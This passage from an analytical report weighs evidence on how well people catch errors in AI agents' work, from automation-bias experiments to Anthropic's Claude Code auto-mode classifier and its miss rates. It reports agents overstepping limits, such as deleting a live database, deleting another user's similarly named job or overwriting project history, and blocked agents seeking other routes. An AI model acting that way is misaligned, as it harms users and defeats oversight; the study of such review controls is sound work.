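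Skitka does not report how many correct directives the crews ignored, so extra caution about following directives could explain some of the improvement. It could explain all of it only if the crews who heard the explanation ignored about a third of the correct directives they would otherwise have followed, which would be a drastic change after a short briefing. Some of these crews probably checked the gauges more often, but the experiment cannot show how many useful directives they ignored in exchange. The test also began minutes after the briefing, so it is a poor guide to how a reviewer would behave a month later.

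*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on crews and individuals, also concludes that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, sounds more pessimistic, stating that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible because training can reduce errors without eliminating them, and even the best-instructed crews followed 43% of the wrong directives.

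### Practice with an aid that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared hearing about an aid's failures with experiencing one. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

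All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, it failed to report two of ten faults during practice. These students kept a record of the faults they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done. The others practised with an aid that reported every fault.

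The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Training | Missed the first silent fault | Missed the second silent fault | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and practice with silent faults | 18% | 18% | About 74% |
| Warning only | 80% | 22% | About 74% |

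The groups were tiny, and the percentages at the first silent fault correspond to 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. But the difference is too large to put down to chance, and it fits how the students behaved before that fault. Those who had met silent faults in training called up about a third more readings per minute while the aid reported nothing wrong.

Every student in the experiment received the warning, so the 80% result does not show whether it helped. Students who had not been warned might have done even worse. A trial in which everyone is trained can show that the training was not enough, but finding out whether it helped requires an untrained comparison group. The same limit applies when researchers give faulty AI advice to professionals who have all completed an AI course. Their mistakes show that the course did not prevent such errors, but professionals without the course might have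 made twice as many.

By the second silent fault, the advantage had nearly disappeared because the other group had improved. They had learned about as much from one failure during the test as their colleagues had from the practice. The practice therefore helped mainly with the first failure. That may hardly justify a day of training for a buyer who orders cartons every week, but a first failure can do serious harm, as it did at the car rental software company whose agent deleted the live database.

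### People learn to distrust one function

Practice with silent faults did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, and 17 of the 23 followed it. With so few students and only one wrong diagnosis each, the experiment could have missed a difference of 30 percentage points. Even so, Bahner and colleagues had predicted that the benefit would be limited to the kind of failure the students had practised, and had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment.

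In that earlier experiment, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Students who had experienced these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not look at the instruments any more often while the aid was silent. Together, the two experiments suggest that people who experience a failure learn to distrust the function that failed, whether the alarm or the diagnosis, and check it more closely, rather than becoming suspicious of the aid in general.

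This is a problem for anyone designing a course for orchestrators, because an agent can fail in many more ways than a fault-finding aid. The buyer's agent can misread a quote, leave out a supplier, order twice or write to the wrong address. If buyers practise only on misread quotes, they may not get better at finding the other errors. A course would have to cover each important kind of failure, including omissions as well as wrong entries.

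The training would also have to be updated as the agent changes. *To Err Is AI!* points out that AI systems often have to give advice in contexts that nobody has seen before. Practice errors collected last year show only how that year's agent failed on that year's tasks. After the company switches to a new model, its reviewers could be well trained to catch mistakes that have become rare but unprepared for the new ones.

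### One early failure, and how long it is remembered

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation* (2010), reports a later, larger experiment by the same research group, in which the task was closer to approving an agent's actions. Once a participant confirmed the aid's diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair itself instead of only recommending it. The 88 participants were again engineering students, and all of them learned to find faults by hand before working with the aid. The experimenters told them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it.

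For half of the participants, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 people who had seen the early error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The difference is probably real, though it depends on the decisions of 11 people.

An early failure by the aid had a lasting effect on behaviour within the session. Among participants who went on to receive 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the failure called up 97% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who had not. They did not take measurably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but it never reached the other group's level.

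A long run of correct diagnoses had no clear effect on how careless people were, though Reichenbach and colleagues had expected it to make them more so. Among participants with no experience of failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. This should not reassure a company whose agent is right hundreds of times in a row, because 20 correct diagnoses over two hours is a much shorter run.

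The simulation also alerted participants to their mistakes quickly, which doesn't happen for many reviewers. If participants approved the wrong repair, the alarm light stayed red. A buyer who approves an order for half the cartons her company needs finds out when the delivery arrives, if the warehouse counts them and tells her. By then she may have approved several hundred other orders and forgotten what she checked on that one.

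### Checking without taking anything in

A record of what a person looked at can be complete even when the person was not paying attention. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 people followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some of the readings they needed, and the other 5 had called up every one. When the experimenters stopped the program and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of these 5 seemed to have called them up with little or no awareness of what was on the screen.

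Something similar happened with the silent faults. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. The experimenters did not ask the students what they had noticed, so some may have seen the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway.

Training people not to skip checks will not help when they open a document without taking it in. Someone who opens the supplier's quote, scrolls to the bottom and closes it has done what the course asked, and a manager who counts opened quotes would record a completed check. Asking her afterwards how many cartons were in a pack would reveal more, and so might a habit of writing down the figure before looking at the agent's version. These experiments did not test whether such a habit can be taught.

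Still, in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked more thoroughly on earlier faults, when the aid was right. They had looked up an average of 89% of the relevant readings on those faults, compared with 49% for students who followed the wrong diagnosis. This is only a correlation, and the more thorough students may also have understood the system better.

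### Lessons about the technology, and about the job

Some courses teach people how AI works instead of drilling them in its failures. One example is the machine-learning lessons for laypeople in Chiang and Yin (2022), *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. The case for such lessons depends on why people accept wrong output.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on research according to which people decide whether to rely on a system by judging how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and how much is at stake. A lesson on how language models invent facts mainly affects the first of these judgments. It could help a buyer who believes the agent looks up every price. It would have helped the students in the flight simulation less,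 since they already underestimated their aid's accuracy and followed it anyway.

Knowledge of the job affects how reviewers judge their own ability. A reviewer who could have found the answer on her own has a reason to trust her own reading when it differs from the machine's. The two spacecraft experiments weakly suggest that this matters. About 74% of the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of the participants without an early failure in the later experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. The later experiment admitted only people who had passed a test in finding faults by hand, and its participants also verified the diagnoses much more completely. But the simulation and the aid had also changed, and the two groups faced different sequences of faults, so the entrance test may explain only part of the difference.

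If it does deserve some, an employer could copy it cheaply. Before approving an agent's orders, a buyer, for example, would have to compare a set of quotes and place the orders herself to a fixed standard. The test would at least identify people who cannot do the job they are supposed to check. It would not be enough by itself, because a fifth of the trial participants who passed and met no early failure still approved the wrong repair.

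Training users also leaves many causes of overreliance in place. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute overreliance to the model, the system around it and the user. The model may write in a confident tone or agree with whatever the user seems to think, and the system may make accepting an answer much easier than checking it. A course can prepare users for both problems, but they will still face them every day after it ends.

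### Training and the time it takes to check

A trained reviewer who checks more will usually need time to do it. Naito counts training among the measures that raise an institution's review capacity, along with hiring and better tools, and his model gives an idea of how long such a gain lasts. If training multiplies capacity by κ once, capacity otherwise stays level, and the amount of work to review grows at a yearly rate g, the training postpones overload by

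ln κ ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

If a course enables buyers to review 20% more orders properly in the same time, and the number of orders grows by 30% a year, the growth cancels out the gain after about 0.7 years (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 1.3). Repeating the course would not repeat the gain unless buyers kept getting faster.

The calculation is about throughput, so a course that made people more accurate but no faster would not change κ. If it made them slower, κ would fall below 1 and the overload would come sooner. Naito accepts that training and similar measures may keep pace where an organisation controls how much work arrives, as in a hospital where a fixed staff uses AI to help diagnose the hospital's own patients.

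### A trial that would settle the matter

None of these training experiments measured whether people caught errors in an agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues measured this, but they had no comparison group that went without feedback. A better trial is not hard to design, and purchasing would be a good setting because each order has a right answer that someone can document.

The trial would need about 330 buyers who already review agents' orders, probably from several companies. Researchers would randomly assign them to three courses of equal length. One group would take a general course in critical thinking. Another would practise on faulty orders and find out immediately which errors they had missed. The third would learn something useful but unrelated, such as new rules on expenses. This third group is needed because a day away from the desk and some attention from management can change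 how people work, whatever the course is about. If buyers in the same office are likely to discuss their courses, researchers should randomly assign whole offices instead, which would require a larger trial.

The test would happen eight weeks later, during ordinary work and without mentioning the course. Each buyer would review 500 orders, 10 of them with seeded errors. At 60 orders a day, this would take a little over eight days. The company would hold the seeded orders so that approving one would do no harm. Buyers should know that tests happen during the year, but not when.

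The trial should include some kinds of error that the practice group has seen, such as a wrong pack size, and some that it has not, such as a price in the wrong currency. Otherwise, a good result might mean only that buyers recognise the examples. Several errors should be omissions, such as the agent never requesting a quote from a supplier, because warnings had no effect on omission errors in the flight simulation. The buyer must also be able to find the evidence for each error, or the trial will measure the software rather than the buyer's review.

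The number of participants follows from the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose untrained buyers catch 40% of the errors and a course would be worth buying if it raised this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² = 384 seeded errors.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but some buyers are better than others. The standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per buyer and ρ measures how similar one buyer's decisions are to each other. With 10 errors each and a ρ of 0.2, which is a guess, the total rises to about 1,076 errors, or 108 buyers per group. With 20 errors each, the trial would still need 93 buyers per group, and the errors would be twice as common, which makes them easier to find. Bahner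 and colleagues had 11 or 12 people per group, enough to detect a drop from 80% to 18% but not a change of ten points.

Counting false alarms would take almost no extra work. Each buyer would also review 490 orders without seeded errors, so the three groups would produce more than 150,000 decisions on such orders. Some of these orders will contain real errors, so an independent expert should examine the ones that buyers reject. Without this count, the main result could be misleading. Suppose a course raises the catch rate from 40% to 50%. If the false alarm rate stays at 3%, d′, which measures how well buyers tell good orders from bad, rises from 1.63 to 1.88. If the false alarm rate rises to 5%, d′ is 1.64, almost unchanged. In that case the buyers have only become stricter, which a memo asking them to reject more orders might also have achieved.

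The company should withhold the results until every buyer has finished the test. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, missing a single fault brought the group without failure practice almost level with the other group. Telling buyers about each seeded error as soon as they approved it would therefore give the untrained group the same kind of practice as the trained group. The analysis should also look separately at the first seeded error each buyer meets, because failure practice made the difference at the first fault in the experiment.

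The trial should record which quotes buyers open and how long they spend on each order, to help explain a disappointing result. Buyers who open more quotes but catch no more errors lack either knowledge or concentration, and another course in asking questions is unlikely to give them either. Buyers who open no more quotes than before have not taken up the habit of checking, or have no time for it. A questionnaire about trust could not replace these records because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, overreliance is a behavior that trust only partly determines.

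Errors are easier to define in purchasing than in work that requires judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models often produce answers that are partly correct or that concern matters of judgment. For example, an agent's summary of a contract can be accurate in every sentence and still give the wrong impression of the risk. A trial using such work would need several experts to agree in advance on what counts as an error. It would also have to leave out the passages on which they could not agree, although these may be the ones a company most wants a person to check.

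## Experiments that change the review procedure instead of the reviewer

A buyer trained to check agents' work still has to remember to open the supplier's quote weeks after the course, when sixty orders are waiting. Her company could instead change the approval screen so that the "approve" button works only after she enters the quoted price per carton. Researchers have tested several changes of this kind. Companies can also plant known errors in the work or let software make some of the decisions.

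### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through a checklist, pause before they settle on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to advice from AI. They suspected that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and act on that, seldom weighing each suggestion and its explanation.

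Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and proposed replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing functions came in three versions:

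- Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
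| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. The three versions did not differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

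The forcing functions brought no gain across all the questions combined. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing function. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so, judging by the published averages, this small loss cancelled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong.

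A rough estimate from these figures suggests that people became slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious. If departing from the AI's choice counts as rejecting it, the catch rate rose from 36% to 52% and the false alarm rate from about 28% to 33%. That would raise d′, which measures this ability, from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Some of the improvement may have occurred simply because people who never clicked the button could not be misled by what was behind it.

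The results only partly support the abstract's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, participants found the forcing functions more complex, but they did not trust them significantly less or want to use them significantly less. However, participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition, also wanted to use the system less with forcing functions (3.44 out of 5) than without them (3.75).

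People with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the others. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between the groups. But the difference between the two gains could be due to chance, and when only the ingredient had to be right, the groups improved almost equally. These results therefore don't show that forcing functions are useless for staff who dislike effortful thinking.

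Participants in the meal task could give their own answer quickly. To give a complete answer for an agent's work, a reviewer would have to redo the job, so a company can ask for only part of the answer, such as the price per carton. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the strongest forcing functions for the few cases where they are likely to change the decision. In purchasing, those might be orders with a unit price far below what the company last paid.

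### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI-written plans in an online experiment. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five writing jobs, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Each job came with a plan and a draft that followed it. One plan contained an unsuitable step, one lacked an essential step, one included irrelevant steps, and two were sound. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the procedure assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the planted error.

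| Group | What people did before the second rating |
|---|---|
| No questions (60 people) | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions (45) | Chose at least one step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it |
| What-if (50) | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both (59) | Answered the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions |

The assumptions group overlooked the fewest errors and the what-if group the most, and the difference between them was statistically significant. Neither group differed reliably from the people who answered no questions. The comparison therefore does not establish that the questions are better than nothing, which is what a company whose reviewers currently click "Proceed" needs to know. The abstract nonetheless presents the assumptions questions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

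A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between tasks and between participants, adds to the uncertainty. It gives the assumptions group the *lowest* accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for people without questions and 58% for the what-if group. It also gives higher accuracy on plans with errors than on sound plans, whereas the raw accuracy was lower on plans with errors. The analysis may have counted wrong judgments as right ones, which would explain both reversals and mean that its results actually favour the assumptions questions. The paper describes the adjusted order of the groups as consistent with the raw one, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

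Participants' impressions were a poor guide to the results. Those who answered both sets of questions rated them as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, but they did not miss reliably fewer errors. Ratings of how much the task had made participants think critically did not differ reliably between groups, even though one group had only clicked a button. The assumptions group changed its readiness ratings most often, which suggests that people reconsidered. But a reviewer can also change a correct rating to a wrong one, and the differences between groups were no longer significant after adjustment.

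In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions questions, the what-if questions and the version without questions. Six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions, which some found tiring. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. The assumptions question led this person back to a step of the plan where the AI had apparently assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material. Several others also reopened the source material to answer the questions. Getting reviewers to recheck the material may be the most useful thing such questions do. The interviews can't show how often the questions have this effect, because participants reviewed the same two documents with each version and already knew them by the second round.

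In the carton example, a question about assumptions might lead the buyer to notice that she can't compare suppliers by unit price without knowing how many cartons are in each pack. The plan would still be sound, so she would approve it. The question would help only if she remembered it when the order arrived.

### Critical remarks beside the AI's suggestions

A forcing function makes the user do something before going on. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested a gentler method called provocations, which are short, AI-written criticisms shown next to the AI's own suggestions. The user can ignore them. The study asked 24 people to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria, such as the size of the grant. Half of the participants also saw a criticism of each criterion in a yellow box. For grant size, the criticism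 might be that a larger grant does not necessarily do more good.

The evidence is mostly qualitative. Participants thought aloud while they worked and were interviewed afterwards, and the researchers looked for themes in what they said. One person realised that they had assumed a simple link between the size of a grant and its effect. Another began by treating box office takings as important, was confused by the criticism, and ended up giving more weight to other criteria. These accounts show how a critical remark can make somebody reconsider a suggestion, but not how often this happens or whether the decisions improve.

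The measured results were inconclusive. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists and voiced more reflections, but neither difference was statistically significant. Differences on questionnaires about reflection and trust were not significant either. With 12 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect. The questionnaire differences were around 0.45 to 0.49 standard deviations. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 65 to 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

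A larger trial of the same task would still not measure how well people review, because the shortlists had no right answer. If two people chose different charities, that would not show which of them chose better. To learn whether provocations help reviewers, researchers would have to attach the provocations to work with known errors.

Participants also described two possible drawbacks in the interviews. Some found remarks redundant or did not know what to do with them, and one compared such text to "legal jargon fluff". Another had less confidence in the finished list because the AI might have failed to ask about something. A buyer who relies on the yellow box to tell her what could be wrong with an order risks a new kind of omission error, because the software that missed the problem may also have written the box.

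### Planting errors in everyday work

Airports use seeded errors in routine work, not only in tests. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if she suspects a threat. If she has found a projected one, the software notifies her, and she inspects the bag again without it. If she misses it, the software notifies her of that too. If she presses the button and gets no notification, she has to treat the threat as real.

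The practice makes targets less rare and gives officers prompt feedback, which they rarely get when screening real bags. In experiments by Wolfe's group, the same combination was the only remedy that helped people find rare targets. It also increased false alarms, which an airport can accept.

Planted errors make reviewers more alert, which distorts a test of the catch rate but is the benefit of planting errors permanently. Fleck and Mitroff's tool search gives an idea of the size of this effect. People who could not correct their answers missed 31% of the tools at a prevalence of 2% and 19% at 10%. If buyers behaved the same way when reviewing 1,000 orders, 20 of them wrong, adding 89 planted errors would raise the share of wrong orders to 10%. The buyers would then catch about 16 of the 20 real errors instead of 14, with one or two more false alarms. Paying for 89 additional reviews to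 stop two or three bad orders is not worthwhile for cartons, but a similar improvement would be well worth paying for in a search for bombs.

An error in an agent's work is also harder to plant than a picture in a bag. If the planted error is a wrong pack size on an order, the supplier's quote behind the order must show the right one. Otherwise the buyers who check most carefully will find a contradiction that never occurs in real orders, and may learn to spot planted errors instead of the agent's own. The planted errors should also vary, because the students in the spacecraft simulations became more watchful only for the kind of failure they had experienced.

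### Leaving fewer decisions to people

The procedure can also be changed by giving the reviewer less to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the company divides decisions about its coding agent's actions among fixed rules, a classifier and the user. The rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. The classifier decides most of the rest, leaving very little to the user.

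The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking and passes anything suspicious to a slower check, which reasons about the action before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The classifier did worse on its test cases when Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Human reviewers are similarly swayed by reasons that sound good.

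| Share of actions | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' work. The 52 overreaching actions were real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. In one example of what the classifier should block, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

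With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at recognising. Anthropic also used these cases to adjust the quick filter, so the results on them are a little less independent.

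When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, an agent that did nothing wrong would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect 20 blocks. So the user mainly has to step in when an agent keeps trying actions the classifier blocks. The user is not asked to review overreaching actions that the classifier misses.

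A company could divide the work differently. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which overreach, and the two stages perform as they did in the tests.

| Actions sent to a person | Decisions for the person | Overreaching actions among them | Overreaching actions that pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Those the quick filter flags | 858 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Those both stages would block | 48 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

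In the last arrangement, about one in six of the actions the person sees is a real problem, compared with one in a thousand if she sees everything. She should find errors more easily when they are that common, and 48 decisions leave time to read each one. But the company might still be better off with automatic blocking. If she recognised half of the overreaching actions and approved the others, she would stop about four, while the classifier alone would have stopped eight. Her contribution would be to release harmless actions, but an agent can often reach the same goal another way when one of those is blocked.

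People may be more useful in deciding what the agent is allowed to do. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change but had not said it could overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, and she could answer a question about that one point more easily than a general request for approval. Anthropic accepts that its classifier is no substitute for careful human review where a mistake would do serious damage. In the company's later comparison with 1,053 paid testers, however, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the humans did.

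### Procedure or training?

Few of these results can be fairly compared with the results of training. The study of provocations has no catch rate, the experiment with plans found no reliable difference from ordinary review, and the classifier's figures describe a program rather than human reviewers. The meal experiment can be loosely compared with Skitka's flight simulation, because both measured how often people followed wrong advice even though the evidence against it was on the same screen.

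Without either intervention, people followed 64% of the wrong suggestions in both experiments. A short explanation of automation bias reduced this to 43% in the flight simulation, and the forcing functions reduced it to 48% in the meal task. The tasks differ too much for the five-point difference to be meaningful, but the comparison doesn't support the view that procedures work and training doesn't.

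Some evidence from medicine supports that view. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which forcing functions improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching doctors about reasoning errors did. Diagnosing a patient differs from checking an agent's order, but both the doctor and the buyer can settle too early on an answer that looks right.

A forcing function also has a practical advantage over a course because the reviewer does not have to remember it. An approval screen that requires the price per carton will still require it in eight weeks. But by then the buyer may have learned to copy the figure from the agent's spreadsheet, and a 15-minute experiment like the meal task can't reveal such habits. The trial of buyers outlined earlier could test this by adding a group that received no course but had to enter its own figure from the quote before approving each order.

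Forcing functions may also help people catch errors of omission. Explaining automation bias did not help participants notice unannounced events in the flight simulation. In the meal task, the simulated AI erred because it overlooked an ingredient that people could see when they looked at the photograph themselves. A buyer who lists the suppliers she expects before opening the agent's spreadsheet might likewise notice that one is missing. But the AI in the meal task always suggested something, so the experiment did not test what people do when a system makes no suggestion.

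### Treating review as a control that can fail

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose that companies test human review of AI agents in drug development and clinical trials before relying on it. Their framework, drawn up by staff of AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, requires a company to specify human review as a control and validate it together with the rest of the workflow.

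The company first scores the risk of using the agent without giving itself any credit for human review:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × effect on patients

Autonomy is scored from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other factors start at 1 and rise if the agent's actions are hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. In one worked example, an agent plans and carries out an analysis of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It scores 8 for autonomy and 1.25 for an indirect effect on patients. Its work is transparent and easy to redo, so the other two factors stay at 1. Multiplying the four factors gives 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is just enough for the "high" category. People approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final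 report, but these approvals do not lower the score. They can count only later, when the company assesses the risk that remains after its controls.

Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain harm. The approval prompt for the carton order gives the buyer too little information, and the founder whose agent deleted his company's database in nine seconds had too little time. An approval can also fail if it comes too early in the workflow, because the reviewer then has little control over what the agent does next.

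A company can check these conditions on paper before any review begins, and doing so would show that many review steps are useless. Meeting the conditions is not sufficient, though, because reviewers may not use the information they have. Some students in the spacecraft simulations, for example, called up every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Only a test with seeded errors would show whether reviewers use the information.

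The framework has not been tested in this way. Its developers based it on a survey of 113 sources, a comparison of existing standards and interviews with 18 experts, then worked through four uses of agents to show how it applies. They describe the multipliers as illustrative and leave each organisation to set its own. They offer a sensible order of work, in which a company decides what a control must achieve, tests the control against that standard and records the result.

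For the buyer's review, the standard could be a catch rate above 50% and a false alarm rate below 5%. To be reasonably sure that her catch rate is above 50%, the company would need to see her catch at least 61 of 100 seeded errors, because with 60 the plausible range still extends just below 50%. The framework also requires companies to define in advance which changes call for a new validation. Obvious examples would be a new model behind the agent or a doubling of the buyer's daily number of orders to review.

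## Usage data, interviews and surveys from working life

In ordinary work nobody knows in advance which items are wrong, so logs, interviews and surveys are better evidence of what reviewers do than of how many errors they miss. Most of this evidence comes from software development, where the tools record every approval and rejection.

### Prompts approved, plans rejected

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The company suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Neither figure measures the catch rate, as the formula for approval rates showed.

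The contrast between the two figures is more useful because it shows that people do push back in some situations. A plan usually comes once per task, in ordinary language, and the user often has an opinion about what it should contain, whereas prompts come by the dozen and concern single commands. But in some of the 39%, users probably just changed their minds about sound plans, and rejecting many plans doesn't prove that users can pick out the bad ones. In the experiment with GPT-3.5 described earlier, people distrusted good plans as often as flawed ones.

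The contrast also fits how users divide the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and list the decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who leaves the method to the agent has little reason to object to individual commands.

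Many commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Skipping checks is less risky in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where agents can do little damage. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues experimented with agents in a sandbox, but Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without checks ran in one.

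The 97% approval rate therefore describes only the prompts that remain. Users have already exempted many familiar commands, so the remaining prompts should be more unusual and deserve more rejections. But people who keep the prompts on may be more cautious than average. The average approval rate can also fall without anyone becoming more careful, for example when a user who approved everything switches off her prompts.

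### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and in auto mode, where a classifier screens the agent's actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every level of severity.

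The result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, but the percentages refer to flagged sessions, and flagging alone could produce the gap. The invented numbers below describe two equally safe modes.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged sessions | 476 | 1,250 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

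In this example, the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. That could happen if the agent works longer in that mode and takes more actions that might trigger a flag. If the systems instead flagged more harmless sessions under manual approval, the true gap would be wider than the published one. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of all sessions flagged in each mode.

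Users also chose their mode. Auto mode became the default only in August, so those who used it in May and June had switched it on themselves. A developer who works on a live system may keep manual approval because a mistake could do serious damage, while someone with a hobby project has no live database to lose. Manual approval would then be associated with more serious harm even if it worked just as well as auto mode. Anthropic could rule this out by assigning new users to a mode at random.

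Even if the difference is real, it may come partly from permissive settings rather than inattentive clicking. Users' own rules still apply under manual approval, so some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, and its classifier checks commands that a manual user would never have seen. A course in reading prompts would not change any part of the 6.3% that came from permissive settings.

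### Do experienced users supervise better or less?

People change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

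Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. These users may instead be checking less, giving the agent harder tasks and interrupting once trouble is obvious. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible explanation, along with the product's default settings, which start every new user on manual approval.

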